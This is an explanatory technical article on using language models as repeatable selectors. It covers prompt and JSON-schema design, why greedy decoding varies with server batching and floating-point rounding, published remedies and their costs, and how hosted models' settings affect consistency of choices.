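# Language models as deterministic selectors: repeatable choices, valid JSON and faithful reasons

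## What is a language model asked to do when it serves as a deterministic selector?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Many software systems use one as a selector, which means that the model receives a list of options and has to return one of them in a format that another program can read. LlamaIndex's *LLMSingleSelector*, a reference page for a programming library that connects language models to collections of data, uses the word for a component that picks a single choice from a list. Developers often also want the selector to be deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same decision in the same case, and transparent, meaning that it states a reason along with its choice.

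### The prompt

Suppose an online shop handles refund requests this way. Rule R1 allows a full refund up to day 30 after the purchase. R2 allows store credit from day 31 to day 60, and R3 refuses anything later. A customer writes about an order that is 34 days old. The shop's software sends the model a prompt, which is the text the model has to work from, along these lines:

```
You are a deterministic selector. Choose exactly one option.

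Options:
A. Full refund
B. Store credit
C. Refusal

Rules:
R1. Up to day 30: full refund.
R2. Day 31 to day 60: store credit.
R3. After day 60: refusal.

Case: the order is 34 days old.

Return only a JSON object with the fields
"choice", "rule_id" and "reason".
```

The right output is `{"choice":"B","rule_id":"R2","reason":"..."}`, where the reason is a sentence such as "The order is 34 days old, and R2 covers days 31 to 60." The payment software needs only the `choice` field. The reason is for customers who complain and for anyone who audits the shop.

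Published prompts contain the same parts in varying proportions. *SABRE* (2026) describes a system that decides which tests to run on an image to find out whether it is unlike the images a classifier was trained on. Its selector gets one line on what each test measures. The line leaves out how well the test performs, so that the model chooses based on evidence about the image and not on the test's reputation in the model's training data. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026), which presents a practice simulator for couples therapists, relies more on rules. The model uses eight numbered rules to decide who speaks next. For example, if the therapist addresses one patient by name, that patient answers, and if a remark is aimed at nobody in particular, both patients answer.

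The closing instruction about format varies most. AG2, a framework for conversations among several agents, ends one of its default prompts with "Only return the role." In *BALAR* (2026), a model judges how well a puzzle host's answer fits each candidate solution, and the prompt requires "STRICT JSON only" and a one-sentence reason for every listed option. One of the judge prompts in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) forbids explanations, and the model returns only a number between 0 and 1, wrapped in JSON.

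Some decisions don't need a language model. *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (2026) sorts the decisions that an agent meets into deterministic checks, which code can settle from structured data; judgments, which require reading free text but have a finite set of answers; and open-ended writing. The refund case as given is a deterministic check, because ordinary code can settle it with two comparisons if the shop's database holds the purchase date. A model becomes useful when the customer writes "it came some time in early October, I think", which makes the decision a judgment. The simple version is still useful for studying selectors because nobody can dispute the right answer. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) uses nearly the same case to warn that a model can interpret the prompt "check eligibility for a refund" in several ways, which lead to different outcomes. It proposes writing the workflow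 as code and calling the model only at set points inside it.

### Where selectors work

LlamaIndex's *Routers* lists choosing a data source for a query as the first use of a router. A router might choose between an index built for summaries and one built for looking up specific passages. LlamaIndex's *Building a Router from Scratch* shows how to build a toy router with two options, "Useful for questions related to apples" and the same for oranges. The first version of the prompt asks for the most relevant choice, and the model replies by copying the line about oranges, including its number. The answer is correct, but the program then has to extract the number from the sentence. The second version requires a format with two fields, an integer `choice` and a text `reason`. For a question about the health benefits of orange peels, the tutorial's final version returns choice 2 with the reason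 "Orange peels are related to oranges".

The program subtracts one from that integer, since Python counts list positions from zero, and calls the data source at the resulting position. The format allows any integer. With two data sources, a choice of 7 crashes the program. A choice of 0 is worse because it becomes minus one, which in Python means the last item on the list, so the query goes to the second data source and no error appears.

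Selectors also decide which agent in a group acts next. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of four specialised agents under an Orchestrator, a model that plans the work and assigns it. On each round the Orchestrator answers five questions, including whether the request is complete, whether the team is stuck in a loop and which agent should speak next. Microsoft later built the design into its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, and declared it stable in July 2026. For workflows that should stay deterministic, however, Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) recommends fixed sequential or concurrent patterns. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, which documents an older tool, suggests that developers consider writing the selection in code or splitting up the task when a prompt has several conditions per agent.

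In other systems the options are candidate answers or actions. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one model proposed four or eight possible next actions for an agent working in a computer terminal. A second, stronger model read the whole list and returned the index of the action most likely to make progress, and only that action ran. Accuracy rose by 5–10%. The options can also be rows in a company's database. Jördening's conference talk *From Thousands to One* described software that automates purchasing and has to pick the cost centre that will pay an invoice. The accounting system requires the cost centre's exact ID, so even a good description of the right department won't work.

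### From scores to a JSON object

A model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary: a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark. It writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software then draws the next token. If token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

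*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

Suppose the refund selector has written `{"choice":"` and the logits for the next token are 2 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, with every other logit too low to matter. The probabilities depend on the temperature as follows.

| Temperature | A (refund) | B (credit) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.1% | 62.9% | 14.0% |
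| 1 | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, the shop makes the wrong decision on roughly one request in six, even though the model scores B well above the alternatives.

Some systems choose directly from the model's token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. The models in *System 1 agents* (2026) return one probability per option in a single pass, with no random draw. Each option has a one-token label, using the letters A to J for up to ten options and other labels for up to 255. *ThinkJev* (2026) also reads the probabilities of the option letters at the position where the answer would begin. For yes-or-no questions, a second judge in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* computes P(Yes)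 / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6, "No" has 0.2 and other tokens have the remaining 0.2, the score is 0.75.

To score options whose names span several tokens, *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each name, plus that of the token that closes the field. Counting the closing token keeps a short name from getting credit for the probability of a longer name that starts the same way. These methods give a probability for each option but no reason for the choice.

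JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a plain-text format for data. A JSON object stands in curly braces and pairs field names with values, and each value is a string, a number, true, false, null, a list or another object. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that an object must have. The shop's could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
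    "choice":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["A", "B", "C"]},
    "rule_id": {"type": "string", "enum": ["R1", "R2", "R3"]},
    "reason":  {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["choice", "rule_id", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An output is schema-valid if it parses as JSON and meets every rule of the schema, even if its content is wrong, as in `{"choice":"C","rule_id":"R1","reason":"banana"}`. A developer can put the schema in the prompt, which doesn't guarantee valid output, or use constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the schema. The `select` function of the Guidance library applies constrained decoding to a plain list of options.

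### What the word "deterministic" changes

The opening line of the shop's prompt is an instruction, which the model receives as text like everything else in its input. It affects the logits and may make B slightly more or less likely. It doesn't change the temperature set in the developer's code, the random seed, or the software and hardware that run the model. If the logits match the table and the temperature is 1, a selector with "deterministic" in its prompt still returns A or C on one request in six.

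Researchers therefore report these settings separately from their prompts. Bhandari and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0 for the model that proposes actions, and their mathematics allows the selector to choose at random by giving each candidate a probability of selection. Jördening's "rule 0" for building selectors is to set the temperature to zero and fix the random seed. He followed it, but when he ran his scripts again before the talk, the outputs had changed. The remaining variation comes from the system that serves the model, so rewording the prompt cannot remove it.

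### Five properties under one label

A shop manager who asks for a "deterministic and transparent" selector wants it to do at least five things. It should make the same choice when given the same input again, return output that fits the schema, choose correctly, keep its choice when irrelevant details change, and give a faithful reason, meaning one that reflects what actually determined the choice. A selector can fail at any one of these while doing the other four.

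**The same choice on repetition.** If only one option is right, a selector that changes its choice is sometimes wrong, so showing inconsistency without error takes a case with two right answers. Suppose the shop mistakenly starts R2 on day 30. An order exactly 30 days old then qualifies for a refund under R1 and for credit under R2. The selector returns A on half the runs and B on the other half, always in a valid object and with the accurate remark that both rules apply and nothing decides between them. Reordering the options doesn't change the split. Each answer is permissible, but two customers with identical orders can get different treatment. A valid format doesn't prevent this. *Deterministic Inference at Scale*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, presented strict JSON output as part of a recipe for determinism. Someone pointed out in a reply that the same schema can carry a risk score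 of 0.52 on one run and 0.40 on the next, which lead to opposite decisions if the threshold is 0.50.

**A schema-valid output.** Suppose the proper rules are back in force, the order is at 34 days, and the selector picks B every time for the right reason, but it writes "Here is the decision:" before the opening brace. A person can read this easily, but a JSON parser fails at the first letter. Jördening estimated that in early experiments with selectors, his team spent about 80% of its time getting models to return JSON and another 10% cleaning up the output. Current models do much better, though small ones still make mistakes. A Japanese developer who ran Microsoft's version of Magentic-One on a model with 20 billion parameters reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework の Magentic を頑張って動かしてみた ( C# ver 1.5.0 での確認 )* that broken JSON from the managing agent kept the workflow from choosing which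 agent should act next. Forcing the managing agent's output into a schema made these stalls rarer.

**A correct choice** is a separate requirement. Suppose the selector in the refund example overlooks R2 and returns C on every run, with the reason "The order is past the 30-day limit." The object is valid, and the reason is faithful because the 30-day limit did decide the choice, while the customer's name and the order of the list had no effect. The choice is still wrong every time. Jördening saw a similar error when he had a model match the station name Lindau-Reutin to a database of about 300 large German stations. The model returned a well-formed ID from the list, but it was the ID for Augsburg. Lindau-Reutin was not in the database, and the schema had no value for reporting that. When he added "none" as a permitted value, the model used it. The refund prompt has the same gap, because a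 selector that receives a case with no order date must still answer A, B or C.

**Irrelevant changes should not alter the choice.** Suppose that, with the botched rules and the 30-day-old order, the selector now gives A on every run, with the reason "R1 and R2 both apply, and A comes first in the list." If someone reverses the options, it gives B on every run, with an equally faithful reason. The choices are repeatable, valid in format, correct and faithfully explained, yet the customer's money depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the three options. To counter this expected preference for the first option, *SABRE* shifts the list by one position at every call. It uses a fixed schedule because a random order would have made runs impossible to reproduce.

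A selector can choose correctly and still give an unfaithful reason. In one case, an order is 34 days old and the customer has mentioned that store credit would be fine. The selector correctly returns B under R2 on every run, with the reason "The customer is happy to accept store credit." It still returns B if the remark is deleted, but it returns A if the remark stays and the order is only 12 days old. The choice depends on the order's age and not on the remark, so the stated reason is false as an account of the decision, even though it passes the schema. This can't be detected from the JSON object alone; someone has to change the facts and run the request again.

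## Why can the same request produce different answers with randomness turned off?

Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, as Jördening noticed when he re-ran his scripts, although in theory the text should be identical every time. The logits differ slightly from run to run, and occasionally the difference changes which token ranks highest. Fixing the seed can't help, because greedy decoding makes no random draws.

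The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for Thinking Machines Lab. He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 responses later diverged from one another too.

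### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which means a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The hardware rounds after every addition so that the result fits the format, and this makes the order of the additions matter. Take the numbers 0.1, 10<sup>20</sup> and −10<sup>20</sup>:

(0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0

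0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1 + 0 = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any digit that the format keeps of 10<sup>20</sup>, so it is lost in rounding. That is an extreme case, but rounding also affects ordinary sums. He took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

A language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each number in the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. Suppose the hardware kept only three significant digits and had to add 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1000. If two workers share the job, one adds 1000 + 4, which rounds to 1000, and the other adds 4 + 4 to get 8. Their combined total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Both procedures work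 correctly, but they round at different points, so they give different totals, and neither matches the true total of 1012.

### How other people's requests affect the arithmetic

A server that runs a language model usually groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. This is efficient because the processor (usually a GPU, a chip built for parallel arithmetic) spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve the whole batch. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a server with ten simultaneous requests produced 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh request raised that to 931. The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish.

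Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic, and each performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every GPU core busy, so each core can compute its own sums from start to finish. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each long sum among several cores and adds their partial totals, like the two workers above. The batch size therefore determines how the additions for the shop's refund request are grouped, even though no one else's text enters the calculation.

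Batch invariance means that a request's output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Ordinary kernels often lack this property. Horace He multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the multiplication with that row as part of a block of 2,048 rows. With inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25.

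Suppose the shop sends a refund request at three in the morning, when the server is empty, and sends it again at noon alongside thirty others. At noon the kernels group the sums differently, which changes the last digits of some results. These differences carry through the later layers of the model, and the final logit for B is slightly lower and the one for C slightly higher. Usually B is still ahead. If the two were almost equal, C now has the higher logit, and the model writes `{"choice":"C"`. It generates the rest of the answer from text that already contains this choice, so it is likely to add R3 and a reason for refusing.

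Batch size is only one part of the server's state that can change the arithmetic. The shop's prompts all begin with the same options and rules, so a server may store and reuse its intermediate results for that opening. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *DETENT* that the sums also depend on how the server divides a request into stages. If it processes 100 tokens in one go and the next 50 one at a time, it groups the numbers differently than if it processes all 150 at once.

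### The older explanation

Many developers used to blame parallelism. They thought that thousands of threads ran at once on a GPU and that each added its part to a running total as soon as it finished, in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), in a note on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, wrote that he had believed this too.

He ran the same multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. If the account were right, the results would sometimes have differed. Some kernels do add numbers in order of arrival, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic way of splitting matrix multiplications that works like this. But a model normally produces text without any such additions. A server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches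 returns exactly the same outputs. A customer can repeat only their own request, while the others vary with the load, which can change the answer. The same would happen on processors other than GPUs.

Two further results support the newer account. When He switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each test text twice alone, then in a batch. In the valid experiments, the top token never changed between the two solo runs, only in the batch.

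### When a choice can flip

Let *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> be the two highest logits in one run, and let *g* = *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub> be the gap between them. Let *ε* be the largest amount by which any logit differs in another run of the same request. In the worst case the leader loses *ε* and the runner-up gains *ε*, so the new gap *g′* satisfies

*g′* ≥ (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *ε*) − (*z*<sub>2</sub> + *ε*) = *g* − 2*ε*

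If *g* is greater than 2*ε*, no other token can overtake the leader, since all of them started at or below *z*<sub>2</sub>. If *g* is 2*ε* or less, a flip is possible but not certain, because the errors may be smaller than the maximum or may shift both logits in the same direction.

Suppose a customer of the shop writes "I bought it about two months ago". That could be day 58, which means store credit, or day 63, which means refusal, and the model's logits for B and C are nearly equal. Models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, the numbers it can represent are 0.0625 apart, so the smallest possible change to a logit in that range is 0.0625.

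| Rounding in this run | Logit of B | Logit of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server empty | 12.5625 | 12.5 | B |
| Server busy, B one step lower | 12.5 | 12.5 | Tie |
| Server busy, B one step lower, C one step higher | 12.5 | 12.5625 | C |

The error *ε* is one step here, so 2*ε* is 0.125, and the original gap of 0.0625 is small enough that the order of the two tokens could reverse. A gap of exactly 0.125 could shrink to a tie, while a gap of 0.1875 would keep the same token ahead. Software needs a rule for breaking ties, and SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, picks the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary.

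Ignoring A, a gap of 0.0625 would give B a probability of 51.6% and C 48.4% at a temperature of 1. The two are almost equally likely, but greedy decoding hides this by outputting only one of them.

Measurements confirm that flips cluster at near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 steps of a small Qwen model run alone with the same steps run in batches of 32. The top token changed at 320 steps in bfloat16, at 45 in float16, which rounds eight times more finely, and at none in the 32-bit format float32. In another float16 run, all 62 flips occurred among the 4.3% of steps where the gap was below 0.05. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five models run in bfloat16, with one to 14 billion parameters.

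The rule depends on the largest possible error, which nobody knows in advance. Chu and colleagues measured a maximum of 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a gap above about 1.8 should be safe. For Qwen2.5-7B the maximum was 4.21, so the gap would have to be above about 8.4. The refund selector with logits of 2, 4 and 1 has a gap of 2, which is enough for the error measured on Llama-3.1-8B but far too small to guarantee the same choice on Qwen2.5-7B. A sample of prompts can also miss the largest error. When Chu and colleagues rechecked every Llama-3.1-8B step whose gap was below 2, only 98.3% of the texts were identical to the reference. They had to raise the threshold to 4 for all the texts to match.

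A selector that returns probabilities can return different ones for the same request even if the top option never changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that converting logits to probabilities amplifies small errors in the middle of the range and suppresses them near 0 and 1. With two options, a shift of 0.0625 in the gap between their logits moves a probability of 50% by about 1.6 percentage points and one of 98% by about 0.1. If the shop sends a case to a human whenever the probability of B falls below 50%, server load can affect whether a case near that threshold goes to a human.

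### How often the answer changes

Xin and colleagues measured how load affects final answers by running the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, with greedy decoding. They changed only the load, running eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16, or 1.2%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with Qwen's staying between 93.7% and 94.0%. Some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so a developer who checks only the average would miss the changes.

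The text changes much more often than the answer because a flip can occur at any step, and most flips only swap one wording for another. Chu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B flipped at 0.48% of steps on a set of maths problems. If every step had that chance independently, the probability of at least one flip would be 1 − 0.9952<sup>200</sup>, or about 62%, for a 200-token text and about 13% for a 30-token JSON object. These estimates are rough because real steps aren't equally risky. Most have a wide gap and a few have almost none.

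Once one token changes, though, the rest of the text rarely goes back to matching the original. Gond and colleagues ran each of 350 chat requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

The order of the fields therefore matters. In the shop's format `choice` comes first, so a change in the wording of the reason comes too late to affect the decision. If `reason` came first, or if the model wrote out its thinking before answering, a harmless early change in wording could lead to a different choice. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which the outputs of models that reason at length diverged within about 100 tokens on practically every problem when the hardware or batch size changed.

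A developer can easily test for this and find nothing, because repeating a request on an idle server produces the same batch every time and therefore the same answer. Varying the batch doesn't always reveal the effect either. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave a small Qwen model texts of exactly 512 tokens, the gap between the top two logits stayed the same at every batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, the gap changed at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 and 16, but at none in batches of 32. The kernel library happened to choose matching kernels for some sizes.

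### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to process every request alone, but that wastes most of the server's capacity. Another is to compute in float32, which produced no flips in the test above. However, float32 needs about twice the memory and computation, and it makes errors smaller without removing them.

**Batch-invariant kernels** fix the problem at its source by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size, even when another order would be faster. Horace He wrote them for the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. His matrix multiplication lost about 20% of its speed. Twelve days after his post, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang based on these kernels. vLLM, another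 widely used serving program, has a similar mode.

The main objection to these modes is that they slow down the whole server, including requests that don't need them. When Gond and colleagues switched on SGLang's deterministic mode because one of the eleven requests in their test needed it, the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

**Checking afterwards** avoids that. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, writes tokens in the normal fast way and then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the wrong token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. If the fast pass has written `{"choice":"C"}` and the check gives B, the shop receives B and never sees C, because the server releases tokens only after the check. Developers can turn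 on the check for individual requests. With it on for one of eleven requests, the server still produced 911 tokens per second.

MarginGate, from Chu and colleagues, checks only near-ties. If the gap between the top two logits is above a threshold, the server accepts the token; otherwise it recomputes that step. With Llama-3.1-8B, this meant checking 18.6% of steps. The method saves less computation when near-ties are more common. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it had to check half of all steps, and the prototype took longer than LLM-42, which checks everything. The threshold comes from tests on sample problems, so a larger error on new text could change a token that the server accepts without checking.

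In Detent, Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once they are running. The variation comes from the software that selects the kernel and its settings based on the batch, such as the number of pieces to split a sum into. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects this selection, six for Llama-3.1-70B, and fixes them in advance. The server keeps its fast kernels, but the developer has to tune the fixed values to the expected traffic. In one test, values tuned for chat made the server take 4.17 times as long on long documents. Retuning can also change the answers in some near-ties.

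*CoRun* (2026) controls the batches without changing the kernels. According to Xin and colleagues, it processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a fixed number of rows, so the kernels always receive the same shape. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens, which cut flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining flips still occurred at a median gap of 0.125.

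**Specifying the whole engine** is the most demanding approach. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call an engine deterministic if it gives bit-for-bit identical logits whenever the model, installation, prompt and sampler state are the same, regardless of how the server batches requests, divides up prompts or reuses stored results. They tested vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes against this definition. On Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all configurations passed every test. On Google's Gemma3-4B, every configuration failed some tests of each type, and vLLM's mode with its FlashAttention 3 kernels matched on only 193 of 296 batch comparisons. Gemma restricts some of its attention to a window of recent tokens, and one kernel used the longest request in the batch to decide whether to apply that restriction. Different logits don't always lead to a different token, but these modes can't guarantee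 the same answer for every model.

The same team wrote an engine, Vosti, to meet the definition. A proof checker verified that the scheduling and storage of results never alter a request's logits, and a second tool verified the kernels. Vosti matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs on a single GPU, and the proof relies on the compiler and hardware behaving as expected.

The published costs look like this:

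| Remedy | Cost or speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, first version (Thinking Machines Lab) | 42–55 seconds for a job that took 26 | vLLM's normal mode |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM (Xin and colleagues) | 1.67–10.3 times the latency | Each program's normal mode |
| LLM-42, every token checked (Chu and colleagues) | 47.5–72% more time | Normal decoding |
| MarginGate (Chu and colleagues) | 9.3–84.5% more time | Normal decoding |
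| Detent (Xin and colleagues) | 1.04–1.17 times the latency | Each program's normal mode |
| Vosti (Qin and colleagues) | 1.36–3.19 times the writing speed | vLLM's batch-invariant mode |

These figures come from different models, GPUs and loads, and mostly from teams comparing their own system with rivals. The highest latencies for the deterministic modes were measured on overloaded servers, where requests queue. When Xin and colleagues gave each system only as much traffic as it could handle, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report. Their own port of LLM-42 was 15% to 20% slower than Detent when 2% of requests needed checking, and about four to five times slower when all of them did. It was slightly faster than Detent for bulk processing of long documents with few checks. On this evidence, Detent is the fastest way to make every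 request repeatable, provided the traffic is predictable enough to tune for. Vosti gives the strongest guarantee, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### What a perfect fix leaves open

All of these guarantees hold for a fixed installation. If the shop moves to another type of GPU, the software may select other kernels, and the chips' built-in matrix multiplication units round differently from one generation to the next. Cooper and colleagues tested an existing remedy, LayerCast, which does its arithmetic in float32. It didn't produce identical bits across their three GPU types for any of the seven matrix multiplications tested. Their own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions and avoids the built-in units. It produced identical bits for all seven, but it covers only matrix multiplications that use the model's weights and leaves attention to other software.

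Changing the number format has a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that bfloat16 and float16 produced different texts on the same hardware. Recomputing the model's last step in float32 when the top tokens were nearly tied made more of the texts agree, but this benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more.

A new version of the model is a bigger change than any of these. Its weights are different, so its logits can differ by far more than a rounding error, and even a choice with a wide gap may change. No kernel can prevent this, so the shop would have to keep the old version or test its cases again.

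The prompt can change without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of outputs differed between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed, which looked like a hardware fault until they held the date constant. An extra space or a reworded rule also makes the prompt a different request. A deterministic server may always answer B when a customer writes "about two months ago" and always answer C when the customer writes "around two months ago".

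## How repeatable are the choices of models used through a hosted service?

Most developers use the leading models through a hosted service, where a company runs the model on its own machines and the developer's program sends it requests over the internet. Only that company can install batch-invariant kernels. The developer controls the text of the request and the settings the service accepts, which for several leading models no longer include temperature.

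### Settings that developers can still change

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave out the temperature, top_p and top_k settings, the last two of which restrict the draw to the likelier tokens. Some values return an error. Claude Fable 5.2 always uses reasoning, writing out its thinking before the answer, and a request to turn this off fails. A request that forces the model to call a particular tool, a function the developer has described to it, also fails. Developers often forced a tool call to get an answer in a fixed format, and Anthropic now points them to its JSON outputs instead. They also can't write the opening of the answer themselves, such as `{"choice":"`, for the model to continue.

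The main remaining setting is effort, which has five levels and controls how deeply the model reasons. Rewording the prompt is a poor substitute for changing it. In Anthropic's tests, a prompt instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can set a temperature or ask for token probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none", and two of the models don't offer that level.

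| Model | Can developers turn reasoning off? | Can they set a temperature? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

Users therefore can't set the temperature to zero on the models in the first two rows. On those in the third row, they can do so only by turning off reasoning, which a selector may need for a message like "I bought it about two months ago".

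Jördening's rule 0 also called for a fixed seed, the number that starts the random number generator. OpenAI's older chat interface accepted a seed and returned a "system fingerprint", a code for the server's configuration, so that developers could notice when it changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide mentions neither the seed nor the fingerprint. A seed would be useful at ordinary temperatures. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks B if it is below 0.90. The seed fixes the number, but a rounding difference might move the boundary to 0.894. The choice then changes only if the number lies between 0.894 and 0.90, which happens with 0.6% of seeds. The benefit shrinks with long reasoning, because the software makes thousands of draws before the model reaches its answer, and a change in any one of them can alter the rest.

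Reasoning also changes where the randomness comes from. If *r* stands for a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of choosing B is

P(B) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r*) × P(B | *r*)

For the customer who bought something "about two months ago", suppose the model's reasoning concludes in 60% of runs that the purchase was 60 or fewer days ago, and in 40% that it was more than 60. Once the reasoning is finished, the answer is almost certainly B in the first case and C in the second. Greedy decoding of the answer alone would not change this split. The token probabilities wouldn't reveal it either, since they would be nearly 100% for whichever option the reasoning had reached. The shop can only discover the split by sending the request many times.

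### The model behind the name

A hosted model can change even when the developer changes nothing. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records two updates in October and November to `chat-latest`, a name that always points to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI recommends other models for production, but these can also change without a new name. On 25 September, it fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

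Anthropic has an optional setting that passes a request to another model if Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline it. This helps keep a service running, but two customers of the shop could then get decisions from different models. A developer who needs to explain a decision later has to log which model made it.

### A service made for selectors

In October 2026 OpenAI opened a service for this kind of task. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a fast way to answer questions with a limited set of answers, using GPT-6 Luna. The developer supplies the question and the permitted answers. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the service returns the probability that a condition is true, one of the developer's options, or a score on an ordered scale. In *Release*, Willison (2026) asked it whether a photo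 of pelicans contained any mammals and received a small JSON object with a probability of 0.0.

The shop could ask for the probability that an order is more than 60 days old and apply its own cutoff in code. The same probability would then always lead to the same decision, although decisions near the cutoff could still change if the probability varied slightly between requests. The software company Box tried the service on 30 insurance certificates and reported the same accuracy as OpenAI's general interface at about five times the speed. That result doesn't show whether the service gives the same answer each time it processes the same document.

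### How often two sampled choices agree

Decision agreement is the share of repeated runs, or pairs of runs, that return the same choice. If option *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* on every run and the runs are independent, two runs both return it with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>. Adding up the options gives

P(two runs agree) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>

Suppose the refund selector returns B with probability 0.90, C with 0.08 and A with 0.02. The probability that two runs agree is then 0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02² = 0.8168. Two customers with identical cases get different decisions nearly one time in five, even though each had a 90% chance of B. The disagreement rate is roughly twice the share of minority answers because either run can return one.

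For *N* runs to agree, the exponent becomes *N*, and the figure falls quickly.

| Probabilities of the options | Two runs agree | Ten runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 81.7% | 34.9% |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 52.0% | 0.6% |

Some researchers count pairs and others count only cases where every run matched, so their percentages aren't comparable.

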